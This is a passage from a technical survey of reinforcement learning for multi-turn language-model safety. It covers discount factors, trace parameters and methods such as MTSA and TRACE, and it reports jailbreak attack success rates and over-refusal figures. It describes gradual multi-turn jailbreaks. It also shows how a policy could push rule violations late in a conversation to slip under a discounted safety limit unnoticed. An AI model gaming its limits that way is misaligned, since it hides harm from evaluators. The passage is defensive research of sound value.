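The denominator $Z(s_t)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every reply the model could write. But it is the same for all replies in a given state, so it cancels when we take logarithms and subtract one reply from another:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left( \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a'_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a'_t \mid s_t)} \right) = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a'_t)$$

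$Q$ is still unknown, but one rollout from each reply provides an estimate. If the two finished conversations score $R$ and $R'$, then $R - R'$ equals the difference in $Q$ on average. The training loss is the squared gap between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[ \frac{1}{\eta}\left( \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \ln \frac{\pi(a'_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a'_t \mid s_t)} \right) - (R - R') \right]^2$$

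In the running example, suppose the assistant currently asks 20% of the time at turn 2 and otherwise goes along. The conversation that follows from asking scores 0 and the other scores −4, so $R - R' = 4$. With $\eta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest when the odds of asking rise by a factor of $e^{0.25 \times 4} \approx 2.7$, so the assistant would ask about 40% of the time. If we scored only the turn-2 replies, the difference would be −1, and the same update would reduce asking to about 16%.

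This approach needs no critic, which Gao and colleagues consider an advantage because a second large model adds memory use and instability. It also generates its training conversations with the current policy. They point out that training only on the last turn of stored conversations teaches a model to continue histories written by another model, when in use it has to continue its own.

### What MTSA achieved

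Guo and colleagues (a different group from the one behind HarmAmp) trained an attacking model alongside the assistant. In each of three training rounds, the attacker pursued 600 harmful goals, and the assistant also received 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacker's conversations had at most five turns, so harm after the fifth turn could not count. A reward model that weighs helpfulness against harm scored the final state of each conversation.

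The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the three rounds. The first row uses the final version of the attacker from training. The researchers tested the last two attacks, which were not used in training, only on Zephyr-7B.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
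| ActorAttack | 43.5 | 12.5 | – | – |
| RedQueen | 57.5 | 19.5 | – | – |

Scores for general ability hardly changed. The effect on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's text reports a 5.62% increase, but its results table shows Zephyr's XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better). These can't both describe the same measurement, so neither figure is reliable evidence.

It is also uncertain how much of the safety gain came from looking ahead, because MTSA combines a new loss, a stronger attacker and repeated rounds of fresh data. Its ablation compared the loss with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better reply in a pair without running a separate reward model during training. MTSA's loss had the higher win rates for safety and helpfulness, but it differs from DPO's in other ways besides looking ahead.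 Guo and colleagues estimate that training on the last turn alone uses 1,792 tokens, against 2,158 for MTSA, which is about a fifth more. Their main results don't include the attack success rate of a model trained only on the last turn.

Ma and colleagues provide a rough substitute, because they trained several methods on the same conversations. Their version of MTSA keeps the comparison of futures but fits it with DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B it did no better than plain DPO, with 69.2% safe responses against 69.4%. On Qwen3-8B it gave more safe responses than DPO (84.8% against 80.2%) but also refused many more of the safe XSTest prompts (38.4% against 26.0%). This doesn't test the full method, since it lacks the original loss, but it suggests that much of the large reductions MTSA reported came from the attacker and the data it generated.

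### Giving some turns more weight

A designer who adds up turn scores doesn't have to weight the turns equally. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, worked with models that handle images as well as text, and gave more weight to turns where the model behaved inconsistently. For each dialogue they generated eight rollouts, and a judge model with access to the full dialogue scored every turn for helpfulness and safety. They then computed

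$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar r_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average safety score at turn $t$ across the eight rollouts, and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of those scores. The reward for a rollout is the sum over turns of $\alpha_t$ times the turn's score, which is its safety score plus 0.1 times its helpfulness score. A turn where four rollouts refuse a harmful request and four comply has a high variance, and so gets a larger weight.

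The idea is sensible, since a model has the most to learn where its behavior is unsettled. But the formula can weight turns almost equally. If safety scores run from 0 to 1, the turn with the four-four split has $U_t = 0.25 \times e^{-0.5} \approx 0.15$. In a ten-turn dialogue where the other turns have no variance, that turn gets a weight of 11.4% and each of the others gets 9.8%. The weights also depend on the scoring scale, which looks like a minor detail, and a wider scale could make them much more uneven.

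The other weakness is that a turn where all eight rollouts comply with a harmful request gets as little weight as one where every rollout is safe. The variance is zero in both cases, so $U_t$ is zero whatever the exponential term is, although the researchers say that this term handles the first case. $U_t$ is also zero for an early turn where every rollout helps with an ambiguous project and the judge's scores show no problem. The weights depend on visible differences in safety between rollouts, which will tend to appear late in a gradual jailbreak.

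This method reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in eight-turn dialogues from 48.92% to 28.06%. SPA-VL, a method that wasn't designed for conversations, reached 30.90% on the same model, although a judge found its answers much less helpful. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the other model Zhu and colleagues trained, refusals on a test of harmless prompts fell from 17.00% to 12.76%. They found that reinforcement learning alone brought only modest gains, and that the model first needed supervised training on about 500 examples, most of them refusals. Their ablation separates these two stages but doesn't compare the variance weights with equal weights.

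### A counter-case: multi-turn safety from single replies

So far the theory favours scores that span several turns, but the evidence for safety is mixed. The strongest result against them comes from *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which improved multi-turn safety with 400 training examples that contain no conversations. Each example consists of a harmful request, one safe response and one harmful response.

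Their paper begins with a proof that seems to rule this out, by showing that a low loss on single replies guarantees nothing about the safety of a conversation. The multi-turn risk is defined as the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns. For any finite set of training prompts, an attacker can open with a message longer than all of them, so that no history in the resulting conversation is a training prompt. Two models can then behave identically on the training set, and so have the same loss, but have risks of 0 and $T$ because one replies safely at every turn of the attack and the other unsafely.

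The researchers note that the argument applies to any training on a finite number of histories, which includes training on whole conversations. Conversations supply more relevant histories than isolated requests do, but an attacker can always produce a new one, so safety depends on how far the training generalises.

TRACE's second theorem says when it generalises far enough. Consider the points in a conversation where the original model might start to write something harmful, and match as many as possible with a point in the training data where the user has the same harmful goal. Then

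$$\text{risk of the new model} \;\le\; \big[\, 1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}) \,\big]\, B + L$$

$B$ is the original model's total probability of an unsafe next token at the points the new model's conversations reach. The covered share $\rho$ is the fraction of $B$ at matched points where training worked, meaning that it divided the unsafe probability at the corresponding training points by at least $e^{\Delta}$. The slack $\varepsilon$ allows for the difference between a bare request and a conversation, which may change the unsafe probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ in each of two comparisons. The leakage $L$ is any increase in unsafe probability at unmatched points.

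Suppose training cuts the unsafe probability twentyfold, the conversational setting can double it, and matched points cover 75% of the original risk. Then $e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta} = 4/20 = 0.2$, and the bound is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 40\%$ of $B$, plus leakage. If the conversation can instead multiply the unsafe probability by five, the ratio becomes 25/20 and there is no guarantee. The guarantee requires $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$, which means the factor by which training cuts the unsafe probability must exceed the square of the factor by which the conversation can raise it. A gradual jailbreak works by making the conversation's factor as large as possible.

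Li and colleagues report no estimates of $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$, so nobody knows whether the condition held in their experiments. The bound also compares the new model's risk with $B$, rather than with the risk the original model would have faced in its own conversations. The evidence that single-turn training works therefore comes from the tests, and the theorem offers a possible explanation of how it works.

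### The discount inside a reply

TRACE does use a discounted return, but the steps are tokens within one safe response. For each token, the researchers compared the probability that the original model gives it with the probability from a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The logarithm of the ratio, $r_j$, is high for tokens that are typical of a refusal. They then computed

$$G_j = r_j + \gamma_{\text{token}}\, G_{j+1}$$

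and used $G_j$ to decide how strongly to train on each token. In a response that begins "I cannot help", the word "cannot" is the clearest sign of a refusal, but "I" comes first and sets it up. If "I" scores 3, "cannot" scores 4 and we ignore the rest, a discount of 0.5 gives "I" a return of 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, so it gets more weight than "cannot". A second part of the loss suppresses likely harmful tokens in the bad response.

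The discount made a large difference to the average attack success rate over seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, which was 43.55% with a discount of 0, 27.14% with 0.5 and 40.26% with 0.9. The researchers chose the discount using the same benchmarks they report, which probably makes the result for 0.5 look somewhat better than it is. A discount of 0.5 has an effective horizon of two tokens, so the result is evidence about how to teach the opening words of a refusal, not about discounting between turns.

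Across five models and the same seven attacks, TRACE's average attack success rate was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous methods. Taking the best rival for each model gives a similar 51.88%. Neither figure is the rate before training. The paper's tables imply an average of about 56% for four of the untrained models, which TRACE reduced to about 29%. (For the fifth, the tables repeat the untrained results of another model to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

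The seven rival methods used the same 400 training examples. Five of them made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, and all seven did so for Qwen-3.6-27B. So single-turn data can help or hurt in conversations depending on the loss, which is roughly what one would expect from the first theorem. TRACE also raised Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 5.48% to 17.23%. X-Teaming, the attack with by far the longest conversations at about 70 turns, still succeeded 53.96% of the time on average.

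### Choosing what to score

Single replies are the cheapest to label. TRACE needed 400 examples, while *MUSIC* (2025), a study of reward models for conversations, describes human annotation of conversation data as prohibitively expensive. Automatic judges lower the cost but make mistakes, and Ma and colleagues found that they often disagree with one another. A second version of Ma and colleagues' method needs no judge during training. It generates conversations from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, and a simple rule checks whether the model's final decision was to refuse in a harmful conversation and to comply in a harmless one. This version matched the judged version fairly closely on Llama and beat it on Qwen.

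A label for a finished conversation may also be more accurate than labels for its parts. Gao and colleagues argue that learned reward models give reliable feedback only on whole conversations. This is plausible for the ambiguous project in the running example, where the outcome is obvious at turn 10 but can't be seen at turn 2.

The main drawback of conversation-level scores is noise. Suppose each of ten replies independently shifts the final score by a random amount of similar size. The final score then has about ten times the variance of one reply's contribution, so the algorithm needs roughly ten times as many conversations to detect that reply's effect. Comparing two continuations from the same point, as MTSA does, removes the variation from earlier turns. This helps a lot at turn 9 but very little at turn 2, when almost the whole conversation is still to come, so the scores are noisiest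 for the early replies, whose long-term effects matter most here.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) found this trade-off in emotional-support dialogues. Running the conversation two turns ahead from each reply worked best, and looking further added more noise than information. With the same number of generated turns, it also worked better than giving every reply in a conversation the same final score. But the best horizon for emotional support may not be the best one for safety. In the running example, an assistant trained to look two turns ahead would still go along with the project, because everything is still going well at turn 4.

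More rollouts reduce the noise but require generating more replies. In a ten-turn conversation, trying one alternative reply at every turn and playing each out to the end takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra replies. Gao and colleagues avoid this by picking one turn at random in each conversation. A safety team could instead concentrate its rollouts on early turns where the user's purpose is ambiguous.

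Whether it is worth rewarding the whole conversation depends on the harm. If the harmful content appears in a recognisable final request, a judge that reads the history can score the reply to that request directly, and the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that this works well. No published test described here isolates the harder case, in which a late refusal can't prevent the harm and only a different early reply would have helped. The arithmetic of the running example implies that training on single replies will fail in that case unless the raters can foresee the outcome or the model generalises beyond what the objective rewards.

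## How much a late harm counts under a discount factor

In the running example, adding up the turn scores teaches the assistant to ask at turn 2 only if the harm at turn 10 keeps most of its weight. A discount factor below 1 reduces that weight with each turn before the harm. At γ = 0.9, the assistant learns to go along with the project, even though the penalty for the harm is larger, before discounting, than the total it gains in earlier turns.

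### The running example with a discount

If the assistant goes along, it earns one point at each turn from 2 to 9 and loses 12 points at turn 10, eight turns after the choice. For γ below 1, its return from turn 2 is

$$G_2 = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \gamma^k - 12\,\gamma^8 = \frac{1-\gamma^8}{1-\gamma} - 12\,\gamma^8$$

Asking returns 0 at any discount, so the assistant learns to go along whenever $G_2$ is positive.

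| γ | Discounted rewards | Discounted harm | Return from going along | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 12.00 | −4.00 | ask |
| 0.99 | 7.73 | 11.07 | −3.35 | ask |
| 0.95 | 6.73 | 7.96 | −1.23 | ask |
| 0.9 | 5.70 | 5.17 | +0.53 | go along |
| 0 (each reply alone) | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | go along |

The choice flips near γ = 0.918. The effective horizon at that value is about 12 turns, which is longer than the eight turns between the choice and the harm. A discount factor whose effective horizon covers the conversation can therefore still be too low, because the harm has to outweigh rewards that come earlier and are discounted less.

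More generally, suppose going along earns $b$ points a turn for $n$ turns and then causes a harm of $H$. Going along wins if its discounted rewards exceed $\gamma^n H$. Dividing both sides by $\gamma^n$ gives

$$H < b\,\big(\gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-n}\big) = b\,\frac{\gamma^{-n} - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount works like an interest rate. Each point the assistant earns grows by a factor of 1/γ per turn until the harm arrives. At γ = 0.9, the rate is about 11% per turn, so a point earned at turn 2 is worth 2.3 points by turn 10. The eight points earned from turn 2 to turn 9 are together worth 13.2 points by then, so the assistant will accept a harm at turn 10 if its penalty is smaller than that.

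The next table gives this break-even harm for an assistant that earns one point a turn from turn 2 until the harm arrives.

| Harm arrives at | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| turn 20 | 18 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 56.6 |
| turn 50 | 48 | 62.0 | 215 | 1,562 |

Without a discount, the break-even harm grows by one point per turn, because each turn adds a one-point reward. With a discount, it grows exponentially. Raising γ moves the problem to longer conversations but doesn't remove it. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, make the same point with an agent that can have one point soon or two points later. At γ = 0.5, the agent learns to take the one point. A larger γ makes it wait for the two points, but for any γ below 1, it takes the one point again if the delay is long enough.

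A designer could raise the penalty instead. In the running example, 14 points would be enough at γ = 0.9. But the right penalty depends on the delay, which the designer usually doesn't know. A penalty large enough for harms at turn 50 would be over a hundred times too large for a harm at turn 10, and would probably make the assistant refuse at the slightest risk. (Another option, discounting rewards and costs at different rates, comes up in a later section.)

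One reasonable defence of discounting is that the conversation may never reach turn 10. If users have a 10% chance of leaving after each turn, only 43% of the conversations that reach turn 2 also reach turn 10, and discounting with γ = 0.9 gives the correct expected harm. This works if the training conversations all have a fixed length. If the simulated users already leave at realistic times, the training data accounts for their leaving, and a discount counts it twice.

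### Where the discount acts

It is easy to think that discounting makes training lenient about late harms in general. That isn't quite right. Here is the return from each turn onward at γ = 0.9, once the assistant has gone along:

| Turn | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +0.53 | −0.52 | −1.69 | −2.99 | −4.43 | −6.04 | −7.82 | −9.80 | −12.00 |

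The penalty counts in full at turn 10, as it would with γ = 1, but its weight in the returns for earlier replies shrinks by 10% with each turn back. By turn 2, the discounted penalty is smaller than the rewards, so the return changes from negative to positive.

The discount does little damage if the assistant can still prevent the harm later. If a refusal at turn 9 or 10 would stop the project, the penalty for not refusing then is barely discounted, so the assistant learns to refuse. The discount is a problem for early replies whose effects a later refusal can't undo.

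Discounting also shrinks the penalty an early reply gets for weakening later refusals, as happens in gradual jailbreaks. Suppose that complying at turn 2 raises the chance of a harmful reply at turn 10 by 30 percentage points. If that reply has a harm of 12 points, the expected harm rises by 3.6 points. At γ = 0.9, only 1.5 of those points count against the turn-2 reply.

The discount also reduces how much the harm counts in any total that starts at turn 1. A harm at turn 10 has a weight of $0.9^9$, or 0.39, and one at turn 30 has a weight of 0.047. This doesn't change which reply is better at turn 2, because counting from one turn earlier multiplies both options by the same 0.9. But it affects the size of the training updates at late turns, and it matters a lot for safety limits.

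### The factor that most implementations drop

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes most reinforcement learning for chatbots, increase an objective by following its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. For the discounted return from turn 1, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\; Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\; \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

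The last term is the change in the model's parameters that makes reply $a_t$ more likely. The middle term, $Q_\gamma$, is the expected discounted return after that reply, and it scales that change.

The formula discounts twice. Inside $Q_\gamma$, a harm at turn $T$ has the weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, which depends on the distance from the reply to the harm. The outer factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ then shrinks the entire update for replies late in the conversation. Multiplying them gives

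$$\gamma^{\,t-1} \cdot \gamma^{\,T-t} = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

which no longer depends on $t$. Under the exact gradient with γ = 0.9, the harm at turn 10 therefore has a weight of 0.39 in the update for every reply, including the one at turn 10 itself.

Most implementations leave out the outer factor, so the harm has a weight of 1 in the update for the turn-10 reply and 0.43 in the update for the turn-2 reply, as in the table above. Nota and Thomas (revised October 2026) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that uses a critic. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight original papers pointed this out. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the usual reasons for omitting the factor.

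The same omission appears in work on language models. In *MARFT*, a framework for training teams of language-model agents, Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) state a discounted objective but write its gradient without the outer discount factor.

For safety training, this omission is mostly helpful. If a gradual jailbreak succeeds with a harmful reply at turn 30, the exact gradient at γ = 0.9 would train the refusal at that turn with less than a twentieth of the strength it uses at turn 1, while the common version trains it at full strength. But the omission doesn't help with the running example, because the outer factor at turn 2 is 0.9 for both options and can't change which one training favors.

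The disadvantage is that the resulting update may not increase any objective consistently. Nota and Thomas prove this with a two-step task that pays one point only if the agent chooses correctly both times. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly, each with its own parameter, and let $p'_1$ and $p'_2$ be their rates of change as those parameters increase. The possible updates are:

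| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted gradient | $p'_1\,p_2$ | $p_1\,p'_2$ |
| Exact discounted gradient | $\gamma\,p'_1\,p_2$ | $\gamma\,p_1\,p'_2$ |
| Outer factor omitted | $\gamma\,p'_1\,p_2$ | $p_1\,p'_2$ |

The last row mixes the other two. For any smooth function, differentiating by the first parameter and then the second gives the same result as differentiating in the reverse order. For the mixture, the two results differ by a factor of γ, so the mixture can't be the gradient of any function unless γ is 1.

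In an extreme case, the omission leads to the worst possible policy. Nota and Thomas construct a three-step task in which an agent picks option A or B, with the same probabilities at every step. Always choosing A earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing B earns −1, then 2, then −100. At γ = 0, each choice is valued only by its immediate reward, so the first step pushes the agent towards A and the second pushes it towards B twice as hard. The third step has no influence because the final reward no longer depends on the choice made there. The agent ends up always choosing B, for a total of −99. The exact gradient at γ = 0 would ignore everything after the first step and lead the agent to choose A.

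The agent in the example has to behave the same way at every step. This is less contrived than it looks, because a language model uses the same parameters at every turn, so what it learns at turn 7 affects turn 2. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. Their proofs cover only the basic update, not complete algorithms such as PPO. They acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

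*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) treats the common discounted policy gradient update as an approximation of the undiscounted gradient. The error is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so it disappears as γ approaches 1. If 1 − γ falls at least in proportion to a suitably decreasing learning rate, training has the same convergence guarantees as training on the undiscounted return. A safety team could therefore start with a discount for stability and gradually remove it.

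However, the bound gives little information about training a chatbot with a fixed γ of 0.95. The bound's constant grows with the number of states, and in a conversation every possible history is a state. The approximation can also lead to the wrong choice on the decision that matters, as it does in the running example at γ = 0.9.

### What a discounted safety limit permits

A discount also affects designs that keep cost separate from reward and limit it. If the limit applies to the discounted cost from the start of the conversation, it has the form

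$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} c_t \Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. Give every violation a cost of 1. At γ = 0.9, a violation at turn 30 counts as $0.9^{29}$, or 0.047. The limit is an average over conversations, so 21 conversations with a violation at turn 30 use up about as much of it as one conversation with a violation at turn 1.

If the assistant violates the rules at every turn after turn $m$, the discounted cost is at most $\gamma^m/(1-\gamma)$, however long the conversation lasts. The last column of the table gives the earliest turn from which the assistant could violate the rules at every turn and still have a lower discounted cost than from a single violation at turn 1.

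| γ | Weight of a violation at turn 30 | How many equal one at turn 1 | Constant violations cost less than one at turn 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.747 | 1.3 | turn 460 |
| 0.95 | 0.226 | 4.4 | turn 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.047 | 21 | turn 23 |

A policy that maximises reward under such a limit can gain reward by concentrating its violations late in the conversation, where they count least towards the limit. An evaluator who checks only whether the model respects the limit won't notice this pattern. The problem gets worse if the developers also train a simulated attacker to maximise the same discounted measure of harm. That attacker would learn to attack early, so the late turns, where the limit is loosest, would also get the least testing.

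Omitting the outer factor from the update only partly fixes this. Algorithms for limits of this kind commonly multiply cost by a penalty weight, subtract the result from reward, and raise the weight while the measured cost is above the limit. Without the outer factor, a violation at turn 30 gets the full penalty in the update for that turn. But if the measured cost is still discounted from turn 1, late violations add little to it, so the penalty weight can stay near zero while they continue.

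A stricter version would apply the limit to the discounted cost from *every* turn onward. An assistant that violates the rules at every turn would then have a cost of up to 10 at γ = 0.9, no matter when it started. In the running example, the cost measured at turn 10 would be the full 12, and the assistant could meet any limit below that only by asking at turn 2. But the algorithm has to enforce a separate limit for every conversation history, and it can only estimate whether most of those limits are met.

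### How the trace parameter fades a late harm

A recipe with γ = 1 can still lose a late harm on the way back to turn 2. Algorithms with a critic often use a second decay factor, the *trace parameter* λ, when they estimate how much better or worse a reply turned out than expected. They begin with the surprise at each turn,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction of the return. If the critic predicted 5, the turn earned 1 and the new prediction is 4, then with γ = 1 there was no surprise. The estimated advantage of the reply combines this surprise with the later ones:

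$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, A_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the critic's original prediction. At λ = 0, only the immediate prediction error remains, so the estimate accounts for later turns only through the critic's next prediction. For values in between, the prediction error $k$ turns later has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$.

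Whether this hurts depends on how accurate the critic is. In the running example with γ = 1, a good critic's prediction drops to −5 as soon as the assistant has gone along, because seven more rewards and a harm of 12 will follow. The harm is therefore included in the surprise at turn 2, where nothing has faded yet, and for any λ, going along comes out 4 points worse than asking.

Now suppose the critic has learned to expect the rewards but not the harm. After the assistant goes along, it predicts 7 more points. The harm then comes as a surprise at turn 10, and only $\lambda^8$ of it reaches turn 2. The estimated advantage of going along over asking is

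$$8 - 12\,\lambda^8$$

This is −4 at λ = 1, +0.04 at 0.95, +2.83 at 0.9 and +5.99 at 0.8. With this critic, any λ below about 0.95 makes the assistant go along, even though the objective has no discount.

A critic is likely to predict harm poorly when harm is rare. It only needs to predict the average harm, not which users are malicious. But if one conversation in a thousand ends badly, the critic gets few examples to learn that average from.

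Researchers accept this risk because a lower λ reduces noise. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) used γ = 1 and λ = 0.8 per turn to train agents that search the web and use tools. On the BrowseComp-Plus search benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 47.5% of tasks with λ = 0.6, 48.1% with 0.8 and 46.4% with 0.85. They suggest that at 0.85 the estimates pick up more random variation from distant turns. These results are weak evidence for 0.8 in particular, because there was only one training run per setting and λ = 1 was not tested.

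Their method includes a partial safeguard. It trains the critic directly on the final outcome, which amounts to using λ = 1 for the critic and 0.8 only for the policy. When a conversation ends in harm, the critic's training target therefore includes the full harm at every turn. In *VETTA*, by contrast, the target is the critic's old prediction plus the faded advantage. With *VETTA*'s settings, an unexpected harm at turn 10 initially enters the target for turn 3 at about half its size, and the critic's prediction needs further rounds of training to catch up.

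### Discounting by token or by turn

The calculations so far treat each turn as one step. If each token is a step instead, γ = 0.99 leaves 4.9% of a harm's weight after a single 300-token reply. In the running example with 200-token replies, eight replies separate turn 2 from turn 10, so the harm at turn 10 keeps about one ten-millionth of its weight when discounted back to turn 2. With 300-token replies, a discount of 0.95 per turn corresponds to a discount of $0.95^{1/300}$ per token, or roughly 0.9998.

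Discounting by token also makes a harm's weight depend on the length of the replies before it. At γ = 0.999 per token, a harm keeps 9% of its weight after eight replies of 300 tokens, but only 0.8% after eight replies of 600 tokens. A model can therefore reduce the weight of a later penalty by writing longer replies before it.

Lambert found that training on single replies usually sets γ to 1, which avoids these problems. Multi-turn training can keep γ at 1 between tokens and use a different value between turns.

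Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* for counting in turns rather than tokens. Their method treats each complete reply as one action, and its critic makes one prediction per turn. They found that ordinary token-level PPO needed both γ and λ to stay at exactly 1.0. Multi-turn tasks can run to thousands of tokens, so even a tiny reduction made the early tokens "effectively invisible" and caused training to diverge. With one step per turn, they could lower both values, and γ = 0.99 with λ = 0.9 worked best. Their method also scored higher than token-level PPO in all five comparisons on a shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle, although the differences in the shopping task were small.

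A drawback of counting only in turns is that every token in a reply gets the same credit. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents that work from images, uses separate discount factors for turns and tokens. It first estimates an advantage for each turn, using the recursion from the trace parameter with one pair of values for γ and λ. It assigns the result to the last token of the reply, then applies the same recursion backwards through the other tokens with a second pair of values.

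A harm at turn 10 is therefore discounted once per turn back to turn 2, then once per token within the turn-2 reply, so the length of the replies in between no longer affects how much it counts. On its own, this two-level estimate brought large but inconsistent gains, and training could become unstable when the intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate.

*VETTA* also uses separate factors, setting γ and λ to 1 between tokens and 0.95 between turns on all four of its benchmarks. It calculates the token-level advantages separately, subtracts their average within each reply, and adds the remainder to the turn-level advantage. The token-level part can then shift credit between the words of a reply without changing the reply's overall credit.

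The γ between turns isn't enough to tell how much of a late harm these methods pass back. The table compares three of them on a harm that occurs eight turns after a reply. The third column assumes that the critic predicts the harm right after the reply, and the last column assumes that it doesn't predict the harm at all.

| Method | γ and λ per turn | Weight if the critic foresees the harm | Weight if it doesn't |
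|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-PPO | 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| VETTA | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Multiscale Policy Optimization | 1 and 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The method with no discount passes the least signal back to earlier turns when the critic fails to predict the harm, even though it appears to give late harms the most weight. Anyone comparing safety training recipes should therefore ask for both numbers and for evidence of how well the critic predicts rare harms.

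Methods without a critic can avoid both kinds of fading. Group relative policy optimization, in its usual form, gives every token in a conversation the same credit, based on the final score, so a harm at turn 10 counts in full against the reply at turn 2. But it also penalizes the harmless replies in that conversation as much as the harmful one. In the Turn-PPO experiments, training with this method collapsed in three of five settings. Li and colleagues attribute the collapses to the uniform credit and to noisy estimates.

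### Experiments that vary the discount factor

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests four discount factors between turns. The paper's method, GTPO, trains a model to solve math problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of problems.

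| Problem set | γ = 1.0 per turn | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 72.15 | 72.47 | 72.78 | 70.57 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.21 | 21.25 | 17.50 | 20.21 |
| Average of the two | 46.18 | 46.86 | 45.14 | 45.39 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 best balances immediate and distant rewards. The evidence for preferring it to 1.0 is weak. The averages for the two values differ by 0.68 points, and with at most three turns, a γ of 0.9 still credits the first turn with at least 81% of the final reward.

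The comparison may also mix two changes: the discount and the partial credit that GTPO gives to wrong answers if their code resembles the code behind correct ones. The scores for γ = 1.0 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a version with neither, and the scores for γ = 0.9 are identical to those for the version with both. In the one comparison where neither version had partial credit, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.18 to 45.29.

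Ding and colleagues measured success at tasks rather than harm in conversations, as did Turn-PPO, VAGEN, VETTA and Multiscale Policy Optimization. This matters because their tasks rarely require weighing early rewards against a later loss. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban comes closest to the running example, since a wrong push early on can make the puzzle unsolvable. VETTA solved 84.9% of these puzzles with only sparse rewards, despite a discount of 0.95 per turn. But a wrong push earns no reward, so even a small share of the later loss makes it the worse choice, whereas the assistant in the running example first earns eight points by going along.

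If the only reward is a score for the finished conversation, and conversations have similar lengths, a discount shrinks the scores of all the options by the same factor. This weakens the training signal for early replies but can't change which of them scores higher. If conversations differ in length, the discount also rewards the model for postponing bad endings. The reversal in the running example requires rewards during the conversation, such as a helpfulness score for every reply. The choice of discount factor matters most in training that combines such scores with a penalty for late harm.

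## Removing the discount and summing over the whole conversation

The most direct fix is to set γ to 1, which makes the return the undiscounted sum of rewards and costs to the end of the conversation. The assistant in the running example then learns to ask at turn 2. But the sum leaves out anything that would happen after the training conversation ends, and it is noisier than a discounted sum. It can also reward a model for prolonging conversations or steering the user.

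### What the plain sum repairs

At γ = 1, a harm of 12 points takes 12 points off the return of every earlier reply, whether it comes at turn 10 or turn 50. The penalty needed to deter a late harm no longer grows exponentially with the delay, and a safety limit on total harm now counts late violations in full.

The outer discount factor that most implementations drop from the gradient also equals 1, so dropping it no longer distorts the update.

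Undiscounted training is already used for agents. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the final reward of a multi-turn task to every response in that task.

### Conversations that training cuts short

This holds only within the training conversation. If training stops every conversation after turn 5 and treats it as finished, a harm at turn 10 has zero weight at any γ. In the running example, going along then earns 4 points, for turns 2 to 5, and asking earns nothing, so the assistant learns to go along.

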